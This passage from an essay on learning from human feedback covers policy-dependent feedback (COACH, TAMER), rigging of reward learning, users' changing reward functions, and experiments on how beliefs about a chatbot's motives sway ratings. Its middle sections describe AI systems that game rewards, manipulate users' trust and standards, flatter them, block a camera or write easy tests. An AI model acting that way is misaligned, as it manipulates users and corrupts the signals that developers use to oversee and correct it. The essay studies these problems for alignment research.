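The likelihood in the action-signalling model, P(*f* | *s*, *a*, π*), contains the action and the target policy but nothing about how the learner usually behaves. Under this model, a correct step should get the same reaction on the first day and the twelfth. The tapering of rewards suggests otherwise, and the 2015 paper acknowledges that the model doesn't fully explain it. But tapering could also come from boredom. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) looked for a reaction that changes from praise to punishment, which boredom can't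 explain.

The researchers asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing the green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dog then made three trips. It behaved as described on the first two, but every dog took the alright route on the third.

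The researchers compared reactions to the first step of that third trip, which was the same step in all three groups. On a scale from −50 to 50, the mean reaction was +9.8 when the dog had been bad, −18.3 when it had been alright and −10.8 when it had been good. The first group's mean differed reliably from the other two, which did not differ reliably from each other.

This feedback is policy-dependent, and averaging can't fix it. Trainers mostly liked the step from one dog and disliked it from the other. Someone who pooled equal numbers of reactions from the bad and good groups would get a mean of −0.5 and might wrongly conclude that trainers had no opinion of the step.

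Praise for improvement can also mislead the action-signalling learner. The median reaction to the formerly bad dog was +24, or 0.48 on Ho and colleagues' scale. A learner that started at even odds and used their likelihood would be 72% confident after one such reaction that the teacher wanted the detour. But the teacher wanted the shortest route and was only pleased that the dog had improved. The learner has to include its own past behaviour in its model of the teacher to interpret the praise correctly.

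### The advantage function

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage function:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* in situation *s*, as the teacher sees it. It corresponds to *V*(*a*) in the equation "feedback = value + noise". *V*(*s*) is the average value of the learner's actions in that situation, weighted by how often the learner takes each one. The advantage is how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour.

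Suppose the dog can do three things at the start: cross the green (worth 0), take the detour (worth 5) or take the shortest route (worth 10). To keep these values fixed, assume it behaves well from then on. The advantage of the detour is 5 − *V*(*s*), and only *V*(*s*) depends on the dog.

- A dog that almost always crosses the green has *V*(*s*) ≈ 0, so the detour has an advantage of +5.
- A dog that almost always takes the shortest route has *V*(*s*) ≈ 10, so the detour has an advantage of −5.
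- For a dog that takes the shortest route with probability *p* and otherwise crosses the green, *V*(*s*) = 10*p* and the advantage is 5 − 10*p*. It changes sign at *p* = 0.5.

So the advantage function predicts that a teacher will praise a poor learner for a mediocre action and scold a good learner for the same action. It also predicts that praise will taper off as the learner improves. For example, the shortest route has an advantage of 10 when the dog never takes it, and this falls to 0 as the dog comes to take it every time. Praise that fades for this reason is a sign that the dog has learned the route.

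MacGlashan and colleagues consider such feedback useful as well as common. A teacher can guide the learner through a series of improvements, give less feedback on what the learner already does well, and use the strength of a reaction to show which changes matter most.

### Learning from relative feedback

If feedback is relative, an algorithm needs to use it that way. MacGlashan and colleagues built one called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). After each reaction it changes the policy's parameters θ by

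Δθ = α × *f* × ∇π(*s*, *a*)/π(*s*, *a*),

where π(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the learner takes this action, ∇ gives the direction in which to change θ to raise that probability, and α sets the size of the step. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence leaves the policy alone. Dividing by π(*s*, *a*) compensates for the fact that common actions collect more feedback than rare ones.

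Since ∇π/π equals ∇ log π, this is the same calculation that Jain describes for Tab, with a trainer's reaction as the reward. It works for relative feedback because subtracting *V*(*s*) from every reward makes no difference on average. The subtracted part contributes

Σ π(*s*, *a*) × *V*(*s*) × ∇π(*s*, *a*)/π(*s*, *a*) = *V*(*s*) × ∇Σ π(*s*, *a*) = 0,

because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1. A trainer who reports advantages therefore pushes the learner in the same average direction as one who reports full values. In both cases COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that small changes can't improve. Trainers can't look inside the learner, of course, so they have to estimate its policy from what they see it do.

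TAMER, an early method that fits a model to a trainer's rewards, treats each reaction as a sample of an action's fixed value, and the learner picks the action with the highest estimate. This can make praise harmful, as MacGlashan and colleagues showed with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a ball and move forward if it saw only a cylinder. They used many rapid rewards, which added up to a large number, to teach it to stay, and then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, but after they rewarded it once more for staying, it moved forward.

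Suppose TAMER's estimate is 8 for staying and 5 for moving forward, and the trainer gives staying a single reward of 1, meaning "yes, still right". Because 1 is below 8, TAMER lowers its estimate for staying. If the estimate moves halfway towards 1, it drops to 4.5, and moving forward becomes the best option. In COACH, any positive reaction to staying makes staying more likely, however small the reaction is.

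The researchers also trained the TurtleBot in five behaviours, such as following the ball or going back and forth between the two objects. COACH learned each one in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts. This was more a demonstration than a fair comparison, because one trainer, who was also an author of the paper, did all the teaching and used the strategies that COACH assumes.

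### Where the advantage function doesn't fit

The virtual-dog study allows a harder test of the advantage function than the one it reports. For a dog that always takes the detour, *V*(*s*) equals the value of the detour, so another detour has an advantage of zero. If trainers' feedback follows the advantage function, they should have given that detour neutral feedback.

| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean reaction | Median reaction | Advantage in the example |
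|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | +5 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 0 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | −5 |

They punished it instead, and the mean of −18.3 is too far below zero to be due to chance. Rescaling the advantages or adding a constant amount of strictness doesn't fix the prediction, because the good dog should still get the harshest reaction of the three. In the data, the alright dog got the harshest reaction, although the difference between it and the good dog could be due to chance.

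Perhaps trainers judged the dog partly against the best route, not just against its own past behavior. They had seen the best route, and their instructions called for speed. A trainer who knows there is a shorter route may scold any dog that takes a detour after showing it can avoid the green, but make an exception for a bad dog that is finally improving.

Trainers may also have compared the dog with what they expected it to have learned by then. Because the researchers had scripted all three trips, nothing the trainers did affected the dog's route. A trainer who had already scolded the alright dog for two detours could reasonably have expected it to take the shortest route on the third trip. With that expectation, *V*(*s*) is close to 10 and the detour's advantage is about −5, the same as for the good dog. This explanation fits the signs in all three groups and the lack of a clear difference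 between the alright and good dogs.

Irritation is a third possible explanation. The good dog had made its first mistake, whereas the alright dog was repeating one that the trainer had probably punished twice. People who think a learner has ignored them tend to repeat themselves more forcefully. That would explain why the alright dog received the most negative feedback.

The study can't separate these explanations, but a follow-up could by telling some trainers that the dog won't start learning until after the third trip. If their scolding of the alright dog then faded towards zero, expectations or irritation had caused it. If it stayed, trainers were probably comparing the dog with the best route. For now the advantage function is best treated as a rough guide. It explains why a reaction can change sign, but its exact values are unreliable, and a learner that subtracted *V*(*s*) precisely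 would be correcting for the wrong baseline.

### Ratings from an earlier version

When the learner is an assistant, its policy changes whenever developers release a new version. A coding assistant might run none of the tests before finishing a task (worth 0 to the user), some of them (worth 5) or all of them (worth 10). Version 1 usually runs none, so users are pleased when it runs some, and the log records something like +5. Version 3 usually runs them all, so its users take that for granted and react with about 0, and they complain when it runs only some.

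Suppose a developer trains version 4 on both logs and treats the reactions as fixed labels. Running some of the tests has a score of +5 and running all of them has a score of 0, so training would push the assistant back towards running only some. Yet every reaction was sincere and sensible when the user gave it.

Cursor already requires fresh data for Tab, though for a mathematical reason. Engineers can partly avoid that requirement with importance weighting, which weights each old example by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take the same action. This doesn't help with policy-dependent feedback, because users of the new version would have reacted differently to the same action.

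Comparisons within one version hold up better. If feedback is the advantage, then the difference between the reactions to two actions *a* and *b* in the same situation is

*A*(*s*, *a*) − *A*(*s*, *b*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *b*),

and *V*(*s*) drops out. Running all the tests beats running some by 5 points in version 1 and also in version 3. So developers could record which version each rating refers to and compare only ratings of the same version, or show users two answers side by side. This removes a shared baseline but not irritation at one particular repeated mistake.

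A drop in praise needs similarly careful interpretation. If users stop sending hearts for something because the assistant now does it every time, a model trained to predict hearts, like the one Han and colleagues built, will wrongly learn that the behaviour has become less popular.

How far this applies depends on whether users are trying to teach. A programmer who presses Tab probably just wants the code, and someone who skips a song may or may not be thinking about the next recommendation. A typed correction looks much more like a message. Extending the dog experiments to assistants is an inference, and the effect could be much larger or smaller with assistants.

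The version number is also only a proxy for the behaviour a user has come to expect. A programmer who was away for a month may judge today's version against one that has since been replaced.

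## Third view: feedback is something the assistant learns to influence

On the first two views, developers need to interpret reactions better, either by removing errors or by working out what the user was trying to teach. On the third view, even perfect interpretation would leave a problem, because training favours whatever behaviour gets better feedback, and one way to get better feedback is to change the person who gives it.

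An assistant that has lost users' trust, and some of their approval with it, can regain that approval either by working carefully or by persuading users that it is careful. Training that maximises approval rewards both methods equally.

An assistant can change a user's standards as well as their trust. A programmer might always want the full set of tests run, until the assistant gradually convinces her that testing is a waste of time. She would then be satisfied with untested code, and a decoder that measured her satisfaction exactly would record a success, although the work is no better. If conversations like this tend to end in higher ratings, training makes them more common, even if nobody intends it.

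### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that learns its goal from people while already pursuing it. Their running example is a child who asks one parent which career to aim for and adopts the answer. Banking is easy to succeed in and brings a reward of 10, while medicine brings 1.

If the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a reward-maximising child asks the mother. The child has then chosen a goal rather than learned one, and Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable. Formally, a learning process gives each reward function *R* a probability P(*R* | *h*) after a complete history *h* of actions and observations. It is riggable if the expected reward function,

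Σ P(*h* | π) × P(*R* | *h*) × *R*,

summed over all histories and reward functions, depends on the agent's policy π.

A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world settle the goal and the agent can only discover them:

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | μ) × P(μ | *h*),

where the sum runs over the possible worlds μ. This holds if the parents always agree and the child doesn't know what they agree on, because asking either one reveals the same fact.

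A process can also be influenceable without being riggable. If each parent independently has a 50% chance of saying either career, the child can't change the odds by choosing whom to ask. But when the parents disagree, the child's goal still depends on that choice. In a chess example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin flip decides which side an agent plays, and its goal is to make that side win. Before the flip, the agent can swap the goals so that it will be rewarded when its own side loses. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process isn't riggable, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

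Riggable processes can lead to stranger behaviour. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1. The child should then ask the father according to either career's reward function, since a banker would get 10 instead of 9 and a doctor would get 1 instead of 0. The child asks the mother anyway, because her answer leads to 9 as a banker and the father's leads to only 1 as a doctor. In another version, the child knows that both parents would say "doctor", so it avoids asking, leaves the question undecided, and pursues the banker's higher reward.

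An assistant could rig its feedback in similar ways. If it can choose when to ask for a rating, it can ask after easy tasks. If the answer to a clarifying question would probably make the task harder, the assistant can skip the question and do the easy version.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy based on counterfactuals. If an agent is told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour, it can write the reward itself. It gains nothing by tampering if its goal is instead to maximise what that person would have written had the agent never been switched on. For an assistant, the equivalent is the judgement a user would have made without ever having used it. Developers can't observe that judgement, though they could estimate it from new users, who may differ from long-standing users in other ways. Armstrong and colleagues also conclude that a learning process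 that humans can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. This is awkward for user feedback, since much of the reason for collecting it is to correct the assistant as it works.

### When the user's reward function can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the changing user into the mathematics. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for moving between states, and one fixed reward function. Their dynamic-reward version, the DR-MDP, has five parts:

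- *S*, the states of the world;
- *A*, the assistant's actions;
- Θ, the cognitive states θ that the user can be in, which cover beliefs and moods as well as preferences;
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to a new state of the world *s*′ and a new cognitive state θ′;
- *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the reward that the user would assign to that step when in cognitive state θ.

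In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The rewards are:

| Bob's cognitive state | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Over ten steps, doing nothing scores 10 × 10 = 100. Showing the theories every time scores −100 once and then 100 nine times, for a total of 800. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions at each step will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Showing the theories scores higher whenever there are at least three steps, because −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 30 for doing nothing. But showing them for ten steps scores −1,000 if every step is judged by the preferences Bob had when he first opened the app.

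Carroll and colleagues argue that calling Bob better off because of these numbers assumes we can compare the rewards of his two selves on one scale. They also give a second example, in which the two selves agree, and we can adapt it to ratings. A user in an ordinary mood rates a plain answer 5 and a flattering one 0. In a good mood, the same user rates them 25 and 20. Flattery puts the user in a good mood for the next answer, and a plain answer ends the mood. Starting from an ordinary mood, ten plain answers earn 50 points, while nine flattering answers followed by a plain one earn 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The assistant scores higher by making the user a more generous rater, even though the user prefers plain answers in both moods.

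### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

If the reward function can change, developers have to decide which version of the user should judge the assistant. Carroll and colleagues compare eight options, testing them on Bob and on Derek, an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and give it −10 at every step.

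The last two columns of the table show what each notion of alignment recommends if Bob starts in his natural state and the interaction lasts at least three steps.

| Notion | Who judges the assistant's actions | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The user at the start | Leave alone | Influence |
| Real-time reward | The user at each step | Influence | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | The user now, looking only at this step | Leave alone | Influence |
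| Final reward | The user at the end | Influence | Influence |
| Privileged reward | A version of the user that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| Natural shifts reward | The user as they would have become without the assistant | Leave alone | Influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each step, but the assistant may not alter how they develop | Leave alone | Leave alone |
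| ParetoUD | Every version the user could become | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Judging the assistant by the user's initial preferences prevents it from changing the standard it is judged by, but it may still change the user as a side effect of meeting that standard, as happens to Derek. This method can also stop a user from changing. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences, the system will keep him that way, and will pull him back if he starts to lose interest. Asking for his preferences again every month may not help, because if he is still a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more of the same.

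Recommender systems judge by the current user when they add up clicks, which fails Bob for the reasons given above. Judging by the final user is worse. With one step left, showing Bob a conspiracy theory scores 100, because the converted Bob does the judging, while doing nothing scores 10. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles judging by the final user, since annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

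Two other notions rely on the judgment of a version of the user who may never exist. A designer can pick a privileged version, such as the calm and well-informed one, but then the designer has made the moral choice and the mathematics only formalizes it. The designer can instead use the person the user would have become without the assistant, which avoids that choice and protects Bob. However, this rules out helping anyone develop better than they would have alone, and it fails Derek, who without the assistant would have gone on dreaming of poetry.

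That leaves two notions that avoid unwanted influence in both cases. The constrained version forbids any change to the way the user would have developed. ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, allows a change if every version of the user finds the outcome at least as good as if the assistant had done nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged in cognitive state θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other improves on for some version of the user without making it worse for another. This permits some useful help. Taylor, who can't decide whether to be a cook or a teacher, would be worst off undecided according to all the possible Taylors, so the assistant may nudge them towards either career.

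But a single dissenting version of a person is enough to block an action, and people who change their minds about something important usually have an earlier version that would dissent. In both Bob's and Derek's cases, ParetoUD permits only doing nothing. It is also unclear what "doing nothing" means for an assistant whose user has just asked it a question. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical.

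### Training only on immediate reactions

Bob is safe from a system that looks only one or two steps ahead, because influencing him takes longer than that to increase the system's reward. Rewarding Tab for a single accepted suggestion seems similarly safe. Training assistants only on the user's next reaction might therefore help.

Carroll and colleagues find that a short planning horizon prevents some kinds of influence but makes others worse. It rules out plans that need many steps and removes the incentive to influence users slowly for a later reward. But it also lets the system ignore the long-term harm of influence that is rewarded immediately. A recommender that looks one step ahead shows clickbait because it gets clicks, while one that looks further ahead may not, because clickbait erodes readers' trust. The same problem applies to flattery. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising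 language models for users' well-being, makes the related criticism that preference labels from a single session reward agreement and validation in the moment.

It is also surprisingly hard to make a system short-sighted. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between an incentive that exists and one that training reveals to the learner. The researchers tested this with an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and takes 1 off the next, so an agent trained only on the current reward should defect, and agents trained in the ordinary way did.

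The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many populations learned to cooperate, even though each learner still trained only on its current reward. The selection step favoured learners whose own earlier cooperation had raised their current rewards. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, sometimes cooperated even without the selection step. Because it usually repeated its previous move, it credited its current cooperation with rewards that its previous cooperation had earned.

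In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed readers' interests faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating learners between separate groups of users, so that no learner would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

The simulation is simplified, and its rules guarantee that articles change readers' interests. But companies also have selection steps. A developer might train on immediate reactions and then release whichever version scores best after two weeks of A/B testing. If one version has made its users easier to please by the second week, that version will have an advantage in the test.

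Delayed measurements can also lengthen the horizon. Carroll and colleagues prove that a recommender that greedily picks each video by predicted watch time for the whole session can still arrive at the best long-term strategy, if its predictions are accurate enough and the company keeps retraining on the results. Cursor also uses a delayed measurement, whether edits persist in the codebase, so it may reward more than the quality of an edit when it first appears.

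The most developed recent proposal is *MONA*, from Google DeepMind (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). It trains each step on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. Rewards from later steps never count towards earlier ones. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass, and its programs did badly on proper tests the researchers had held back. With MONA, its programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on the held-back ones.

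Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to control the approval it receives now, for example by making the overseer think a step will turn out well. They say that MONA can't cure sycophancy, because sycophancy takes only one step.

MONA also needs approval that doesn't depend on what happens after the action. When the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the results of simulating the rest of the task, multi-step reward hacking came back. This creates a dilemma for user feedback. If a programmer waits to see whether an edit works, their verdict is better informed, but using it as the reward brings the edit's consequences back into training. Judging the edit at once avoids this, but the programmer is then easier to fool.

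Learning to predict good approval is also hard. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces a MONA experiment in which an agent on a grid can cheat by blocking a camera. The agent cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA with perfect approval. With the best learned model of approval, it also never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. The training runs were short, so longer ones might narrow that gap.

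A longer horizon does not solve the problem by itself either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes models trained on simulated counselling, first one reply at a time and then over whole conversations. In both cases, the reward model's scores kept rising after performance on a separate benchmark had begun to fall. Both kinds of training also produced some of the same tricks, such as asking several questions at once. However, these models learned to exploit a reward model, which is easier to demonstrate than a lasting change in a real user.

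### Which influence is legitimate

The main objection to the third view is that good assistants are supposed to change people. A tutor who improves a student's taste in proofs also changes which proofs the student will praise. If we counted every such change as manipulation, an assistant could avoid manipulating people only by never teaching them anything.

Carroll and colleagues accept this, and their best illustration is the case of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she assigns a reward of −100 to being nudged and 10 to being left alone. Once energised, she assigns 100 to being nudged and −100 to being left alone. Apart from their names, the states, actions, probabilities and rewards are the same as in Bob's case. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but any rule based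 only on those quantities must treat them alike.

Even a complete record of what users want at every moment can't show which changes in those wants were acceptable. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about alignment in general, arguing that a system can satisfy people's expressed preferences whether it respects their agency or shapes what they want. The theory needs a standard from outside the feedback, and researchers have offered several.

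One standard is what the person would want under ideal conditions. Carroll and colleagues trace it to the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer and to Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. This standard gives a sensible result for Bob, who presumably wouldn't believe the conspiracy theories if he knew more. But developers can't collect ratings from users under ideal conditions, so they would have to guess what those users would want.

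*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) looks instead at how the person arrived at the new preference. It deals with people whose moral judgements shift over time, and argues that a system should follow a change that reflects well-formed preferences, but may ignore one that comes from considering less of the information. This test is easier to apply, since developers can sometimes check whether a user read the relevant facts. But a user who deliberates carefully can still go wrong if the assistant chose which facts to show.

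Another option is to ask people which changes they want. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order some. Her first request is partly about her own future preferences. The DR-MDP can't represent such a wish directly, because its reward functions score the assistant's actions, not changes from one reward function to another. Scoring those changes too would let Alice's wish count, but someone would still have to decide whether her later self may cancel it.

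Krueger and colleagues suggest judging the means by which a system changes people. They don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence, so they would remove the incentive to change people rather than reward the learner for keeping them the same. An assistant trained this way could still teach its users, but it would not be rewarded for making them easier to please.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that optimising a conversational agent for a single objective led to sycophancy or made users disclose less. The researchers therefore combined many signals and compared the new agent with the old one in a three-week deployment, with about 6,700 users in each group. Retention improved, and five of the 13 behaviours they rewarded rose clearly: positive mood, agreement, appreciation, insight,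 and behavioural activation, which in therapy means taking up worthwhile activities again. A therapist would hope to see the last two. Agreement and appreciation could have risen because the agent helped more or because it had become more agreeable, and the counts alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

Judging how the assistant influenced the user at least gives developers something to inspect. The assistant gave the programmer a good reason to skip the tests if it pointed out that she would run the script once and delete it, but it deceived her if it said the tests had already passed when they hadn't. She might press thumbs-up in either case, so developers would have to read the conversation and check the claim.

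## Do people rate the action or the agent they see behind it?

Researchers can test whether people rate just the action by keeping the system the same and changing only what they tell each group of users about it. If feedback is a noisy label on the action, groups that see the same output should react alike on average. The groups should differ if feedback is a message, or partly a judgment of the agent.

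People react to the motive they see behind an answer, use their reactions to try to change what the agent does next, and credit it with outcomes it didn't cause. It is less clear how much this matters to a developer who only compares two answers from the same model. If a belief about the model raises every rating by the same amount, the ranking of those answers stays the same. The belief distorts only comparisons between two models, or between the same model at two different times.

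### Listeners who steer their music player

The best evidence of steering is the music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways. Each participant spent two five-minute sessions with a custom player and could like, dislike, skip or restart each song. The player picked songs at random regardless of what listeners did, and only the descriptions of the system differed.

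Half of the listeners read that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend new music to them at the end. The other half read that the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, some listeners learned that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, some that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest got no new information.

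Listeners who thought the algorithm responded to likes and dislikes used them on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who thought it responded to listening time. The paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9, but the ratio of these averages is 1.8. Separately, expecting recommendations added 3.6 likes and dislikes and 3.0 skips within the first five seconds of a song, and shortened the average time spent on each song.

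Cen and colleagues define their naive and strategic users with two formulas. *Z*ₜ is the song at step *t*, *B*ₜ is what the listener does (such as "listen for 50 seconds and press like"), and *U*(*Z*ₜ, *B*ₜ) is how much the listener gets out of it. A naive listener looks only at the current song:

π_naive(*Z*ₜ) = argmax_*B* *U*(*Z*ₜ, *B*)

A strategic listener chooses a policy for all *T* songs at once:

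π_strat = argmax_π E[Σ *U*(*Z*ₜ, *B*ₜ)], summed from *t* = 1 to *T*

The later songs depend on the listener's earlier behaviour and on how the listener imagines the algorithm works. Only the strategic policy changes with that imagined algorithm and with *T*, so the experiment varied both, using information about likes or listening time to change the imagined algorithm and the promise of recommendations to lengthen *T*.

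Suppose a listener values hearing a song to the end at 3 and skipping it at 0 (these numbers are invented). She believes that if she listens, the player will follow it with similar songs worth 1 each, and if she skips, it will keep playing a mix worth 2 each. With *n* songs to come, listening is worth 3 + *n* and skipping is worth 2*n*. She therefore skips a song she enjoys whenever more than three songs remain, and the log records the skip as a dislike.

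In this model, a naive listener has no reason to press the like button, because pressing it doesn't make the song sound any better. Every like is therefore an attempt to tell the algorithm something. Real people may also press it out of habit or to express pleasure.

### Were they just pleasing the experimenters?

Telling people that an algorithm attends to likes comes close to asking them to press the button. Cen and colleagues give three reasons why such experimenter demand can't explain their results:

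- Each listener saw only one description of the study's purpose, and it didn't reveal how the algorithm worked. Those who expected recommendations still behaved differently on every measure.
- Listeners who heard about listening time gave 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes than those who heard nothing new, although neither group's instructions mentioned likes.
- The promise of recommendations led people under 35 to make many more fast skips, while older people hardly changed theirs. A general wish to please should not depend on age in this way.

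The second reason is the most convincing. The first does not rule out that people took the task more seriously when they expected something in return. They also used the pause and rewind controls more, which give an algorithm little information about taste.

Another result fits the strategic formula poorly. If listeners pressed like only to get better recommendations, the information about likes should have mattered most to those who expected recommendations. The researchers found no clear sign of this. One possible explanation is habit, since people who use likes to shape recommendations in their own music apps may keep doing so when they have nothing to gain. Listeners may also have wanted to be understood, and so used whichever signal they thought the algorithm used. That would be closer to the message view than to self-interested planning.

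In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described steering algorithms in their daily lives, though this figure is rough. ChatGPT sorted the free-text answers in ten separate sessions, and the share it classified as steering had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of steering, which may have prompted people to recall some.

The answers show why steering can distort a comparison within a single system. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Another withheld the thumbs-up from songs they liked, to stop similar ones from filling the feed. In both cases, the feedback didn't match how much the person enjoyed the song. A user of an AI assistant might similarly praise a mediocre answer because it finally cited its sources. That praise would mislead developers who want to know which answer served the user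 best, though it is a good guide to what the user wants next time.

Steering also distorts comparisons between systems. Cen and colleagues describe a platform that tests a new algorithm and sees more clicks. Users may like the new recommendations less and click more to correct them, in which case the platform would release the worse algorithm.

### One chatbot with three motives

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how people's beliefs about a chatbot's motives affect their judgment of it. They asked 310 people to talk with a mental-health chatbot for about half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, one group read that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about their well-being, and a third that it was manipulative. About half of each group talked to a chatbot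 based on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and the rest to ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those who read the caring statement believed it, as did 79% of those who read the neutral one but only 44% of those who read the manipulative one. Participants rated their agreement with each statement about the chatbot from 1 to 7:

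| Average rating | No motives | Manipulative | Caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 |
| GPT-3: empathetic | 4.15 | 3.88 | 5.24 |
| GPT-3: gave effective mental-health advice | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 |
| GPT-3: would recommend to a friend | 3.89 | 3.83 | 4.83 |
| ELIZA: gave effective mental-health advice | 1.24 | 1.09 | 1.26 |

One sentence describing GPT-3 as caring raised people's rating of its advice by almost a full point. Describing it as manipulative made it seem less trustworthy but barely changed the rating of its advice. For ELIZA, no rating differed reliably with the description. People thought its advice was so poor that a bad motive could hardly lower their opinion, and a good motive apparently couldn't make up for the advice.

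The differences look much larger if we group people by the motive they said they perceived. Those who thought GPT-3 was manipulative rated its advice 2.13, and those who thought it was caring rated it 4.73. But people reported the motive after the conversation, and a bad conversation may have convinced them that the chatbot had bad intentions, so only the comparison by assigned statement shows the effect of the belief.

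The same problem affects the evidence that the effect grew during the conversation. The researchers scored how positive each message was. When people came to see GPT-3 as manipulative, both sides' messages became steadily more negative. The users' scores fell by about 0.002 per message on a scale from −1 to 1, or roughly 0.1 over 50 messages. MIT News describes a matching rise among those who saw it as caring, but the rise was weak and appeared only in the chatbot's messages. With ELIZA, neither group showed a reliable trend.

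Such a spiral is plausible because GPT-3 responds to the user's tone, which ELIZA mostly can't do. But this also means that participants didn't all see the same text. Someone who expected care may have written more warmly and got warmer replies, so part of the gap in ratings may reflect a real difference in the replies.

### Experiments from 2026

Three experiments from 2026 apply the same idea to newer models. All used live chats, so the wording varied from user to user, but the model and its instructions stayed the same.

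In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. Only the banner above the chat differed between groups. A warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust. A stronger warning, which added that such agreement harms relationships and well-being, also lowered people's ratings of the answers' quality by 0.14 standard deviations.

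A shift of 0.14 standard deviations could noticeably change how many users give a thumbs-up. Suppose the rating depends on the same judgement, that this judgement follows a bell curve across users, and that 60% of users would normally give a thumbs-up. The shift would lower that share to about 55%, a drop as large as the true difference between the plain and the flattering answer in the earlier example.

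In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some first saw its actual instructions, including one to hide that it was trying to persuade them. Compared with the other participants, this group rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale and the chatbot 5 points colder out of 100. Their opinions also moved about half as far, by 6.3 points instead of about 13.

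In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) gave 488 people an adviser with a harmful hidden goal. For about half of them, the interface flagged the adviser's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the chat. These participants judged the advice more biased and less actionable, and the adviser less well-intentioned. But the flags also highlighted the manipulative phrases, so participants learned to read the text more critically as well as learning about a motive.

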